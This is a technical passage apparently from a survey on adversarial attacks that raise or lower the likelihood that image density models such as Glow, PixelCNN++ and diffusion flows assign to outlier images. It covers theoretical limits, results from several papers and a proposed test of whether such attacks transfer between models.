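Most programs don't compute that average. Nalisnick and colleagues, for instance, approximate it with a single draw of the noise. One draw can exceed the limit, but is very unlikely to exceed it by much. The average density over the noise equals Q(x), so by Markov's inequality the chance that one draw exceeds Q(x) by a factor of 2^k is at most 2^(−k). For a gain of 0.01 bits per dimension, k is about 31 and the chance is less than one in a billion. This bound holds only if the detector draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, because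 an attacker who knows the draw in advance can aim for a spike in the density.

Fractional pixel values require a small correction. The noisy versions of an image x fill a cube with sides of one level, and the cubes of two fractional images can overlap, so their probabilities can add up to more than one. To avoid double counting, choose as many non-overlapping cubes as possible from those with a probability of at least 2^(−bD). There are at most 2^(bD) of them, and each remaining cube of that probability is less than one level from a chosen one. The attacker therefore gains no more than from one extra level of budget. For static drawn evenly from the continuous range 0 to 255, the limit becomes

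log₂ 255 − log₂(2ε + 2)

With a budget of 8, this is 3.82 instead of 3.91.

Pope and colleagues drew their static from that range and added noise when scoring, so 3.82 is the safer figure for their experiment. By the formula, a budget of 4 can lower the score only to 4.67, so the attack that reached 4.2 must have used a larger budget. This supports the guess that the budget was 8.

All this assumes that the program computes the density correctly. Glow is numerically unstable on static, and rounding errors could produce scores that no real density would give. If attacked static scored well below 3.82 with a budget of 8 and fresh noise, the likely cause would be a numerical error.

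### A grid within reach of every image

A simple model comes close to the limit from the counting argument. For a budget of 8, it restricts each pixel value to a grid of the 16 values 8, 24, 40, and so on up to 248. Every whole number from 0 to 255 is within 8 of one of them, so rounding each pixel value to the nearest one turns any image into a grid image without exceeding the budget. A uniform distribution over the 16^D grid images gives each one exactly 4 bits per dimension, only 0.09 above the limit. For budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 32, grids with 86, 29, 8 and 4 values per pixel give 6.43, 4.86, 3.00 and 2.00 bits per dimension.

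Near-lossless image compression uses the same kind of rounding. The method in *Deep Lossy Plus Residual Coding for Lossless and Near-lossless Image Compression* (2022) guarantees that no pixel value is off by more than τ levels. It makes an approximate copy of the image, then rounds the remaining errors to multiples of 2τ + 1, which is 17 when τ is 8.

A model of photographs can hide this grid in the same way as it can hide a model of house numbers. Let p be any model of photographs, however good, and mix it with the uniform distribution g over the grid:

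p′(x) = (1 − w) p(x) + w g(x), with w = 2⁻⁶¹⁴

A grid image has a probability of at least w × 16^(−D) under p′, so its negative log-likelihood is at most 614 + 12,288 = 12,902 bits, or 4.2 bits per dimension. Every image, including images of pure static, therefore has a neighbour within 8 levels that scores at most 4.2 bits per dimension, which matches the attack on Glow.

Each photograph's log-likelihood falls by less than 2⁻⁶¹³ bits. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − w to 1, so p and p′ have the same test likelihood in practice.

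One can also make a resistant version of p by removing all probability from images within 8 levels of typical static and rescaling the rest to sum to one. These images are all too rough to be ordinary photographs, so the test likelihood is practically unchanged. Good test likelihood therefore can't show whether a model resists the attack.

The weight 2⁻⁶¹⁴ is far smaller than it needs to be. Theis and colleagues describe an argument by van den Oord and Dambre (2015) that uses a mixture with a weight of 1% on a good model and 99% on a bad one. The mixture gives any image a log-likelihood at most 4.61 nats lower than the good model does, or about 0.002 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. If the bad model is the grid, every image has a neighbour at 4.00 bits per dimension under the mixture.

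A gradient attack might not find the grid, because p′ is practically the same as p one level away from it. An attacker who knows about the grid can round the pixels, but a small change to g makes this knowledge unnecessary. The changed g puts 87% of each pixel's probability on the 16 grid values and spreads the rest over the values in between, with slightly more on those closer to the grid. It has a weight of 1% in the mixture. Grid images still score about 4.2. Unmodified static now scores about 10.5, better than the 11 it gets from Glow, because g gives it a higher probability than p does. Moving any pixel value one level toward the grid then improves the score, so a search in small steps can reach the grid. Photographs still score practically the same as under p.

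Nobody has shown that training produces anything like this grid in Glow or PixelCNN++. The construction concerns what test likelihood can rule out, and a designer still has to attack a trained model to learn how it behaves.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, made a similar argument about classifiers built from one density model per class. Even if few images have a high density, many inputs can be close to them, because slightly enlarging a region in high dimensions can vastly increase its volume. Increasing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion.

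In their example, most inputs of the first class lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a few lie inside the ball. Most inputs of the second class lie in a distant shell, and a few lie in the same ball. The model is exact for the second class but spreads the first class evenly over the ball and its thin shell. In high dimensions, nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model is almost perfect by the usual measure of distance between distributions. But it gives the first class far too little density inside the ball. An attacker can move an input from the thin shell slightly inward and make the model confidently assign it to the second class. The input's likelihood under the model only increases, so a likelihood threshold doesn't catch the change. This works for about half of all inputs.

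Fetaya and colleagues start from normal inputs and have to cause a classification error. In the grid example, the inputs are outliers and only have to reach a high likelihood. Neither example depends on the model fitting the data poorly.

### Outliers with less randomness

The limit of 3.91 applies to uniform static because such static can't be compressed. For a large collection of equally likely images that takes h bits per dimension to record, the same count gives

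h − log₂(2ε + 1)

The formula adds no limit on an attacker who perturbs images of house numbers with a budget of 8. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives these images an average of 2.389 bits per dimension. A code therefore exists that uses no more than that on average, so h is at most 2.389. Subtracting 4.09 from h gives a negative number, and scores on whole-number images can't be negative anyway.

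Flows give simpler images higher likelihoods even without an attack, and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) tries to explain why. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) concludes that an image's likelihood ranking depends mainly on its entropy (roughly, how random its pixels are) and much less on what it depicts.

A bad score doesn't guarantee a useful limit either. Dalal and colleagues tested samples from a generative adversarial network, which averaged 6.52 bits per dimension under PixelCNN++. But if the network makes each image from 128 numbers of 32 bits, it can produce at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different images, so h is at most 1.33 and the limit is again negative for a budget of 8.

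Static with less contrast falls in between. If each pixel value varies around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 20 levels, h is about 6.37 and the limit for a budget of 8 is 2.28. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out an attack that brings this static below the photographs' average of 3.4 while leaving it looking like noise.

Simple pictures with added noise allow even larger gains, because an attacker can remove the noise. In an experiment described by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, an ordinary compressor needed about 3,100 bits to store a noisy black-and-white picture of a cross. The best approximation at about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. If someone randomly changes each pixel in a picture of a house number by up to 8 levels, an attack allowed to change each pixel by the same amount can undo all the changes and recover the original likelihood.

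## What unconstrained optimization finds

Without a perturbation budget, gradient ascent continues until no small change within the pixel range raises the likelihood. On models of colour photographs, the search has ended at smooth or nearly single-coloured images with higher likelihoods than the photographs. These likelihoods may be model errors, but a perfect model can give the same result.

### Overrated regions and empty peaks

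A model overrates a region if it gives the images there more total probability than the true distribution does. For example, if the grid hidden in a model of photographs has a weight of 1%, one in every hundred samples from the model is a grid image, even though cameras never produce such images. Comparing the model's samples with real photographs would reveal the error.

The likelihood can also be correct if the region is very dense but so small that almost no samples fall in it. The standard example is the centre of a Gaussian, which in high dimensions lies far outside the typical set. Suppose images follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model matches this distribution exactly. The gradient of the log-likelihood at x is −x, so ascent from any start leads straight to the centre. Yet the chance that a sample lies less than half the typical distance from the centre is below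 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposes that outliers can have higher likelihoods than the training data because regions of high density can lie outside the typical set.

It is hard to tell which explanation applies to a blank image. Suppose one photograph in a billion is a single shade of grey, with all 256 shades equally common. Each of these blank images then has a true probability of about 2⁻³⁸, or 0.012 bits per dimension, compared with around 3 for an ordinary photograph. A correct model would therefore assign these blanks a far higher likelihood than almost any other image. The PixelCNN++ detector of Dalal and colleagues gave a black image 0.008 bits per dimension, so it would generate one about once in 25 million samples. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, too few to show whether that rate is too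 high.

### How the densest image depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density thresholds even when the model is perfect. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether something is an outlier depends on the thing itself, not on how a file represents it.
2. An invertible change of representation loses no information, and every set of images keeps its probability.
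3. With unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should therefore reach the same verdict in every such representation.
4. By the change-of-variables formula, however, a density threshold can reach different verdicts in different representations, which contradicts step 3.

Ordinary image files already involve such a change. They store something close to the square root of the light intensity. Let x be the intensity for one pixel value, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let z = √x be the stored value. Then

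density of z = density of x × 2z

Suppose a perfect density model for light intensities assigns the same density to two blank images, a bright one with z = 0.9 everywhere and a dark one with z = 0.1. When the density is expressed in stored values instead, the bright image is more likely by log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits per dimension, although neither image has become more or less common. That difference is nearly as large as the score of an average CIFAR-10 photograph under Glow.

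Le Lan and Dinh prove that the ranking can change in any way one likes. Take a density p that is positive everywhere and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. Leave all coordinates unchanged except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from 0 to x_D

A change of coordinates can stretch the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), where p is the old density and s is a score that favours outliers. The true density in the new coordinates is p(x) divided by this factor, which is exactly s(x).

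Knowing that a flow's latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian also isn't enough to tell which individual images should have high density. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible map that swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The map rotates a small area around the midpoint of the two points, like a whirlpool, and leaves everything outside it in place.

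### Pixel values as fixed coordinates

The main reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that nobody changes the coordinates in practice. Detectors score the stored pixel values, and an attacker has to raise the likelihood in those same coordinates. This reply is correct for the attack, because the attack has a definite target and its success can be measured. It is even stronger for PixelCNN++, which assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, because renaming the 256 values doesn't change any image's probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs, but they point out that the choice of which inputs to treat as identical is similarly arbitrary.

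But fixing the coordinates doesn't make them suitable for finding outliers. Le Lan and Dinh note that engineers tuned film and camera sensors for other purposes and dataset creators shrink images in arbitrary ways.

They also give an example where a density threshold fails in ordinary pixel coordinates even though the density is perfect. They draw 15,625 separate pixels, of which about one in 1,000 is white and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The rest are spread evenly over near-black colours that take up 1,000 times as much colour space as white, so white and near-black have the same density, and the dark grey has a tenth of it. A threshold rejects the dark grey pixels, although they look much like their neighbours, and accepts the white ones, which stand out. People see the white pixels as a rare group, but the threshold depends only on the density at each individual colour.

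The argument explains less convincingly why attacks on static succeed. One Glow model assigns static and photographs likelihoods about 12 bits per dimension apart. Switching between light intensities and stored values barely changes this gap, because static and photographs both mix dark and bright values, and closing it would take a representation that no camera maker would choose.

Le Lan and Dinh also assume that the true density is positive everywhere. Rival work they mention assumes instead that normal images and outliers never overlap. A perfect model would then give every outlier a density of zero in any representation, so the high likelihoods of house numbers must come from errors in the model. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. But if the noise has a standard deviation of one level, changing one pixel by 50 levels from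 its value in the nearest photograph lowers the log density by 1,250 nats. A threshold in pixel coordinates would still easily reject such an image.

### Six attacks on a flow from a diffusion model

*Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE* (Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) attacks a pretrained diffusion model for CIFAR-10. By learning to remove noise from images, a diffusion model learns to estimate the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. These gradients define a differential equation that deterministically maps each image to a Gaussian latent vector. This mapping is a continuous normalizing flow, and the program uses it to score images in the same way as with flow matching.

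They tested six attacks on a set of 20 samples, using Adam for up to 500 steps. The table shows their example images. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so budgets of 0.06 and 0.16 are about 8 and 20 levels. The last column converts the log-likelihoods, which I assume use natural logarithms, to bits per dimension by dividing by 0.693 and subtracting the result from 7.

| Attack | Start and limit | Log-likelihood per dimension | Bits per dimension |
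|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean photograph) | – | 2.33 | 3.6 |
| Near a photograph | photograph, 0.06 | 3.49 | 2.0 |
| Near a photograph, with a reward for fine detail | photograph, 0.06 | 2.18 | 3.9 |
| Random region | Gaussian noise, 0.16 | 1.27 | 5.2 |
| Random region, raising only the base density | Gaussian noise, 0.16 | 0.92 | 5.7 |
| Unrestricted | mid-grey, pixel range only | 3.72 | 1.6 |
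| Latent space | a photograph's latent vector, 0.16 | 6.69 | −2.7 |

The unrestricted attack produced nearly monochrome images with higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 test set. The attack near a photograph smoothed it, and the attack from a random region never reached a higher likelihood than that of the average test image. None of the attacks found an image that was both very likely and hard to compress, and Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the density estimate is robust against such attacks.

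That conclusion depends on how well the searches worked, and there is good evidence that they stopped early. Arvinte and colleagues also scored seven plain-coloured images without any optimization, and these reached between 4.63 and 7.55. The unrestricted attack could have produced any of these images, but in the example it ended at 3.72. Saved as a PNG file, that image still takes up about 60% of its uncompressed size, compared with less than 2% for the plain ones, so a lot of faint detail remained. Arvinte and colleagues report that the unrestricted and latent-space attacks had not fully converged. The random-region attack was the least stable and sometimes diverged, which they take as a sign of gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are a poor guide to better images even where those exist.

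A limit on what any search could achieve doesn't explain the random-region result either. For this kind of noise and a budget of 0.16, the counting argument for bounded perturbations allows scores down to about 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 2.5 if the reported noise level of 0.2 is a variance rather than a standard deviation. The attack stopped at 5.2. Either the model assigns low density to everything in that region, or the region contains higher-density points that the optimizer didn't find.

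### The latent-space attack and the solver

The attack with the highest score searches among latent vectors instead of pixels. It maps a photograph to its latent vector, changes each latent value by at most 0.16, and runs the differential equation backwards to get an image. It then differentiates the image's log-likelihood with respect to the latent values and repeats. The limit applies only to the latent vector, so the pixels can change by any amount. In one case, a vehicle turned into the silhouette of a cat. Most results were very smooth, and some kept the outline of the original photograph.

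A Gaussian model of the two neighbouring pixels in the earlier example suggests why this search is easier. Its standard deviation is 84 levels in the direction where both values rise together and 13 in the direction where they differ. A latent change of 0.16 therefore moves the pair by 13 levels in the first direction but only 2 in the second. This lets the search make broad changes in brightness without overshooting in the directions where the likelihood is steepest. Arvinte and colleagues did not have to tune the learning rate for this attack.

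Nearly all of the example image's gain in likelihood must come from the change in volume. The image scores 4.36 per dimension above the clean photograph. If the photograph's latent values look like draws from a standard Gaussian, moving each of them 0.16 toward zero raises the log base density by only 0.11 per dimension. The remaining gain of about 4.2 must come from the volume term, provided the attack started from that photograph and the solver returns nearly the same latent vector when it encodes the new image.

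The latent-space attack reaches −2.7 bits per dimension, and the best plain-coloured image reaches −3.9. The scores are negative presumably because the program evaluated the density at single points. A detector that adds dequantization noise would give both images worse, possibly much worse, scores.

The solver, which follows the differential equation in small steps, also introduces error. To save time and memory, Arvinte and colleagues attack a fast 21-step version and score the final image with an accurate 1,001-step version. The fast version also uses one fixed random vector to estimate the volume changes, while the accurate one draws a new vector at every step. Even the fast version needed 48 GB of memory and about 34 seconds per run, or nearly five hours for 500 runs.

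The attacker thus has the exact gradient of an approximate likelihood. Part of the apparent gain can come from exploiting the approximation:

| Example image | Fast solver | Accurate solver |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Random region | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Unrestricted attack | 4.88 | 3.72 |
| Latent-space attack | 4.67 | 6.69 |

The unrestricted attack reached a higher likelihood than the latent-space attack under the fast solver, but a lower one under the accurate solver. This is because the fast solver overestimated the likelihood of the unrestricted attack's image and underestimated that of the latent-space attack's image. Under the accurate solver, the unrestricted attack still kept most of its lead over the clean photograph (1.39 of 2.50), so the gradients are still useful. Euler's method, a simpler solver with the same running time, overestimated the likelihood by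 twice as much.

### Noise under this flow and under Glow

Pope and colleagues call Glow extremely sensitive to attacks and Arvinte and colleagues call their density estimate robust, but their results on noise differ less than these descriptions do. The attack on Glow ended at 4.2 bits per dimension and the random-region attack at about 5.2, and neither reached the average for test photographs.

The two numbers don't show which model is more robust:

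- **Start.** Pope and colleagues used uniform static over the full pixel range. Arvinte and colleagues used Gaussian noise around mid-grey, which has less contrast. They don't give its score before the attack, but the faintest uniform noise they tested scored 1.11 without any optimization, close to the 1.27 that the attack reached. The actual gain may have been small.
- **Budget.** Pope and colleagues probably allowed 8 levels, and Arvinte and colleagues allowed about 20.
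- **Search.** One group took 100 signed steps with Glow's own gradient, and the other took up to 500 Adam steps with the gradient of an approximation.
- **Model.** Unlike Glow's likelihood, the diffusion model's depends on a numerical solver and an estimate of the volume change.

Running both searches on both models, starting from the same noise images, would separate these effects. The budget should be large enough that the counting limit is well below the photographs' average.

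### Blank, blurred and cartoon-like images

Some outliers get misleadingly high likelihoods without any optimization. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute this to the simplicity of the images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment in which they repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels in random noise, which raised its likelihood. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* reports a similar experiment with five flow architectures. The simpler the image, the higher its base density, and in the three flows whose log-determinant varies between images, that term rose as well.

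*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a method for finding images with the highest density under a diffusion model. The usual way to generate an image is to start from noise, follow the gradients of the log-density and add fresh noise at every step. Their method stops adding noise at a chosen point and follows the gradients alone. For Gaussian data, this produces practically the most likely clean image given the noisy image at that point. For photographs the result is only approximate, but on CIFAR-10 none of the 512 ordinary samples they compared with it had a higher likelihood.

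Switching when the picture is very noisy gives blank images, switching at moderate noise gives cartoon-like drawings, and switching at low noise gives blurred photographs. The training collections contain no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 photographs of faces at six strengths, and blurring always raised the likelihood. Across all the versions, they found a 97% correlation between log-likelihood and how little information the image contains, measured by its compressed file size. Most of these images were artificially blurred, some heavily, so the correlation among untouched photographs could be weaker.

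Ordinary sampling almost never produces these images, so the region they occupy must have little total probability despite its high density, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. The absence of cartoons from the training data doesn't prove a modelling error, because a limited dataset would also miss a dense but tiny region.

Real collections contain a milder version of the same effect. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trained a network that outputs the log-probability of an image and scored 50,000 ImageNet test images with it. Greyscale photographs, which are a minority of the collection but not outliers, form a separate group with much higher probability than colour ones. In a greyscale image, one colour channel determines the other two, so it should be far more predictable to a good model.

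Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, give evidence that models also assign too high a likelihood to simple images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found the training image with the lowest likelihood, a very complex one. They then trained a new Glow on that image alone. The new model still gave many simple images a higher likelihood than the image it was trained on, and its ranking of the test images correlated with the original model's (0.89 and 0.84 at two stages of training). For iGPT, an autoregressive transformer, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.94.

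A single complex picture provides no evidence that simple pictures are common, so if a model trained on one prefers simple pictures, that preference has to come from the model and the way it learns. When a search under an ordinary Glow ends at a smooth image, we can't infer from the high score whether such images have high density among photographs, because Glow would probably have scored them highly either way.

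## Whether attacks transfer between density models

An attacker without the detector's parameters could attack a similar model and submit the resulting input to the detector. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether this works between density models. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from experiments done for other purposes.

### A test for transfer

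Let A be the attacker's model and B the detector's. A fair test would run as follows.

1. Choose start images that B's threshold rejects, such as static. House numbers are unsuitable because a CIFAR-10 model usually accepts them anyway.
2. Raise their likelihood under A within a fixed budget, and check that it has risen. If the attack fails on A, its failure on B shows nothing.
3. Round the images to whole numbers.
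4. Score them with B's own program and count how many pass B's threshold.
5. Attack the same start images directly on B, with the same budget and number of steps, and round and score the results.
6. As a control, add random changes of the same size to the start images and score those under B.

The transfer test has to use B's program because detectors handle dequantization differently. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister et al., 2020), for example, adds half a level to every pixel value when scoring with Glow, instead of random noise. The test also has to use B's threshold, because two models can score the same kind of image very differently. Static scored about 11 bits per dimension under one Glow model and 15.8 under another.

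Counting how many images pass isn't enough. With a small budget, even the direct attack on B may fail to reach the threshold, and a partial transfer would then look like none. A finer measure compares the two gains, with all scores in bits per dimension under B:

transferred share = (start score − score after the attack on A) / (start score − score after the attack on B)

A share of 1 means the attacker loses nothing by not having B, a share of 0 means the attack on A gains nothing on B, and a negative share means the attack makes B's score worse.

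For a single small signed step, the share depends only on how often the two models' gradients have the same sign. If gᴬ and gᴮ are the gradients, a step of size α along the signs of gᴬ raises B's log-likelihood by about

α Σ sign(gᴬⱼ) gᴮⱼ

while a step along B's own signs raises it by α Σ |gᴮⱼ|. Let a be the fraction of pixel values on which the signs agree, weighted by the size of B's gradient. The share is then 2a − 1. Unrelated gradients agree half the time and give a share of zero, and 60% agreement gives a share of only 0.2. Anyone with two models can measure this from one gradient of each, before running a full attack.

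The result could depend on how A differs from B, so four comparisons need separate tests:

- the same architecture and training set with another random seed
- another architecture of the same family, such as RealNVP instead of Glow
- a flow against an autoregressive model, in both directions
- the same architecture with another training set

A different random seed is the smallest difference two separately trained density models can have. If an attack doesn't transfer between two Glow models that differ only in their seed, it is unlikely to transfer from Glow to PixelCNN++.

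### Likelihood correlations between models

If two models rank images by likelihood in the same order, an image that gets too high a likelihood from one is more likely to get too high a likelihood from the other. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how closely these rankings agree between Glow models with different training sets and architectures. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used CIFAR-100, which has photographs similar to CIFAR-10's in 100 classes, and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection. The rank correlation in the table is 1 when two models put the images in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

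| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, every pair | above 0.96 |
| Full Glow and a small Glow that sees only patches of 8 by 8 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Glow and a histogram of differences between neighbouring pixels | above 0.83 |
| Glow trained on FashionMNIST and Glow trained on MNIST | 0.85 |
| The same two training sets, with fully connected layers | −0.2 |

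An ordinary Glow ranks photographs in nearly the same order whatever its training set, and even the scores can be close. The model trained on Tiny Images gives CIFAR-10 photographs 3.41 bits per dimension, and one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 gives them 3.40. The two models differ more on house numbers, which they give 2.34 and 2.07 respectively.

The histogram row shows what the models have in common. For each pixel, Schirrmeister and colleagues subtract the average of the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, sort the differences into 100 bins, and add up the logarithms of the bins' frequencies. The sum ranks images much as Glow does, although it isn't a proper log-likelihood. An attacker could therefore build a crude substitute for Glow without a neural network, replacing the bins with a smooth curve to get a gradient.

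What an image depicts has little influence on its likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies and combined the strengths of one image's frequencies with the positions, or phases, of another's. The mixture looks more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlates below 0.05 with that image's likelihood and above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the strengths.

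These correlations don't establish that attacks transfer, because they describe ordinary images. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a part shared by both models and a part specific to that model. If the shared part varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1 bit per dimension and the specific parts with 0.1, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99. But an attack on model A raises whichever part of its score responds most to small pixel changes. A part that hardly differs between photographs can still change sharply when pixels move in some direction, or vary much more around static. The transferred share could therefore be near 1 or near 0 even when the correlation is 0.99.

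There is some evidence that models differ more from one another away from their training data. Choi and colleagues compared five Glow models with different seeds and found that latent distances from the origin varied more between models for images of house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10, the training data.

The architecture also matters, as the last row of the table shows. Ordinary Glow uses convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with layers that connect all positions directly, the agreement between the clothing model and the digit model disappeared. The new clothing model also gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits in 81% of random pairs, compared with 15% for the convolutional one, although its average score on clothing was worse (4.8 against 2.9 bits per dimension). So the shared ranking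 comes partly from the convolutions, and an attack that relies on it might fail against a detector without convolutions.

The same paper supports only a coarser comparison between flows and autoregressive models. It reports how often each model gives a random normal image a higher likelihood than a random outlier, for nine pairs of datasets. Glow and PixelCNN++ differ by at most 5.5 percentage points on any pair. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the normal set and house numbers as outliers, the figures are 8.8% for Glow and 12.6% for PixelCNN++.

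Yet the two families still differ on individual images. Subtracting the log-likelihood of a Glow trained on Tiny Images from that of the CIFAR-10 Glow raises the 8.8% to 93.9%, because most of what the two models share cancels. Subtracting that of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images instead raises it only to 16.6%. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to this PixelCNN++ improving on Glow much more for CIFAR photographs than for house numbers.

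PixelCNN++ may also depend more on its training set. When Lu and colleagues trained it on a single picture, it gave higher likelihood to images that superficially resembled that picture than to simple images in general, unlike Glow and iGPT. Training on one picture is an extreme case, so this is only weak evidence that attacks might transfer less well between PixelCNN++ models trained on different collections.

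### Contrast changes without a gradient

An attacker can also change an outlier's likelihood without a substitute model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, did this by multiplying the contrast of each dataset by a single constant. To defeat detectors that reject unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones, they chose each constant to make the outliers' likelihoods match those of normal images.

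A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Doubling the contrast of the house numbers lowers their likelihoods until the two likelihood distributions coincide. Static starts with likelihoods that are too low, so Zhang and colleagues raised them by reducing its contrast to 2%. Its pixel values then span only about 5 levels, and a person would see an almost plain grey square.

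They repeated the experiment with variational autoencoders. The table shows the contrast factors for the outlier sets they used with both types of model.

| Training set | Outliers | Factor for Glow | Factor for the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.07 | 0.3 |
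| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10 | 0.4 |

Zhang and colleagues set each factor for one model, so this doesn't test transfer. In the first five rows, the changes for the two models go in the same direction and differ only in amount. The digits in the last row need more contrast for Glow and less for the autoencoder. Presumably Glow gives unmodified digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and this autoencoder gives them a lower one. Lower contrast could still raise the likelihood under both models.

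If so, an attacker facing a one-sided threshold doesn't need the exact factor. Reducing the contrast of the celebrity faces to 8% should get them past both models trained on SVHN, while reducing it to 70% would probably get them past only the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with a second published set of Glow weights and reported similar results, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one training run.

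Reducing contrast to 2% moves a pixel value of 250 to about 130, a far larger change than the gradient attacks' budgets allow. With a budget of 8, an attacker can move each value at most 8 levels toward mid-grey, which reduces the average squared deviation of static by about 18%. Under a Gaussian centred on mid-grey, the penalty for static falls by the same 18%, whatever the correlations between pixels. If this Gaussian gives photographs an average of 3.4 bits per dimension and static 11, the attacker gains about 1.5 bits per dimension, compared with 6.8 for the attack by Pope and colleagues under Glow.

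A transfer test should therefore include this contrast change as a second control. If images attacked on A gain only about as much likelihood under B as images moved 8 levels toward mid-grey, the attacker could have achieved about the same gain without A.

### Samples from an adversarially trained flow

Pope and colleagues report one experiment in which the effect of an attack seems to transfer from one flow to another, although this attack lowers likelihoods rather than raising them. They trained a flow on photographs that an attack with a budget of 8 had made less likely, then generated new images from it and scored them with a flow trained on unmodified photographs. The generated images had low likelihoods, comparable to those produced by an attack of the same strength.

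Their Gaussian analysis explains why one would expect this. Let the data follow a standard Gaussian in n dimensions. The strongest lowering attack of length ε pushes each sample x straight away from the centre, so its log-likelihood falls on average by

ε · E‖x‖ + ε²/2

where E‖x‖ is the average distance from the centre. A Gaussian fitted to the attacked samples has the same centre and a larger variance. New samples from it are, on average, exactly as unlikely under the original model as the attacked ones, because the average log-likelihood depends only on the average squared distance, which the fit reproduces. For 3,072 dimensions and ε = 1, both lose about 56 nats.

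The second model has learned to generate samples with the same statistics as attacked images, so the damage isn't confined to the exact images the attack produced. This is little evidence about raising likelihoods, because lowering a photograph's likelihood is easy. Random noise with a budget of 8 is enough to lower it under RealNVP, so the generated images may simply have been noisy.

Photographs altered to fool a classifier also had low likelihoods under Song and colleagues' PixelCNN, which was trained without information about the classifier or the attack. A change computed for one network therefore usually acts as noise for another and lowers a photograph's likelihood. An image of static is already noise, so an attack that fails to transfer should leave the image's likelihood about the same.

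### A hypothesis and how to refute it

The evidence suggests that changes that smooth an image or lower its contrast should transfer, because many density models assign higher likelihood to such images, while changes that exploit responses peculiar to one network should not. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis.

The earlier attack on neighbouring pixels with values 180 and 60 transfers between two Gaussians. Moving each value 8 levels toward the mean of 120 gained 5.0 nats under a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95, and it gains 12.4 nats under one with a correlation of 0.98. The earlier coupling-layer attack may not transfer to another flow. It gained 47 nats by changing the visible pixels so that the network assigned a hidden pixel a much smaller scale factor, and it gains nothing if the other flow's network doesn't respond to those changes.

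If the hypothesis is right, transfer depends on the budget. Without a budget, gradient ascent tends to end at smooth images, which should score well under most convolutional models. When Schirrmeister and colleagues fixed the coarsest part of Glow's latent vector and optimized the rest, the fine detail blurred away and only the overall shape remained. With a budget of 8, an attack can't make static smooth, so much of Glow's 6.8-bit gain probably came from peculiarities of that trained network, and the transferred share should be well below 1 even for a Glow trained from another seed. An attack's gain can shrink even on the same network, as it did when Arvinte and colleagues switched to a more accurate solver.

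Attacks on image classifiers often transfer between separately trained networks, which is a good reason to doubt the second half of the hypothesis. A weakness that seems peculiar to one network may be common to many. Density models could share such weaknesses too, especially if they have the same architecture.

A direct test would split the change found on A into a smoothing part, which moves pixel values toward mid-grey or the average of their neighbours, and a remainder. A least-squares fit can estimate the smoothing part. The test would then add each part separately to the static and score the results under both models. The hypothesis is wrong if the remainder raises the likelihood under B about as much as under A, or if the smoothing part raises it under A but not under B. If the remainder transfers between seeds but not between architectures, the weakness is specific to the architecture,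 and an attacker would need to know only which kind of model the detector uses.

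## Modified scores and robust training as defences

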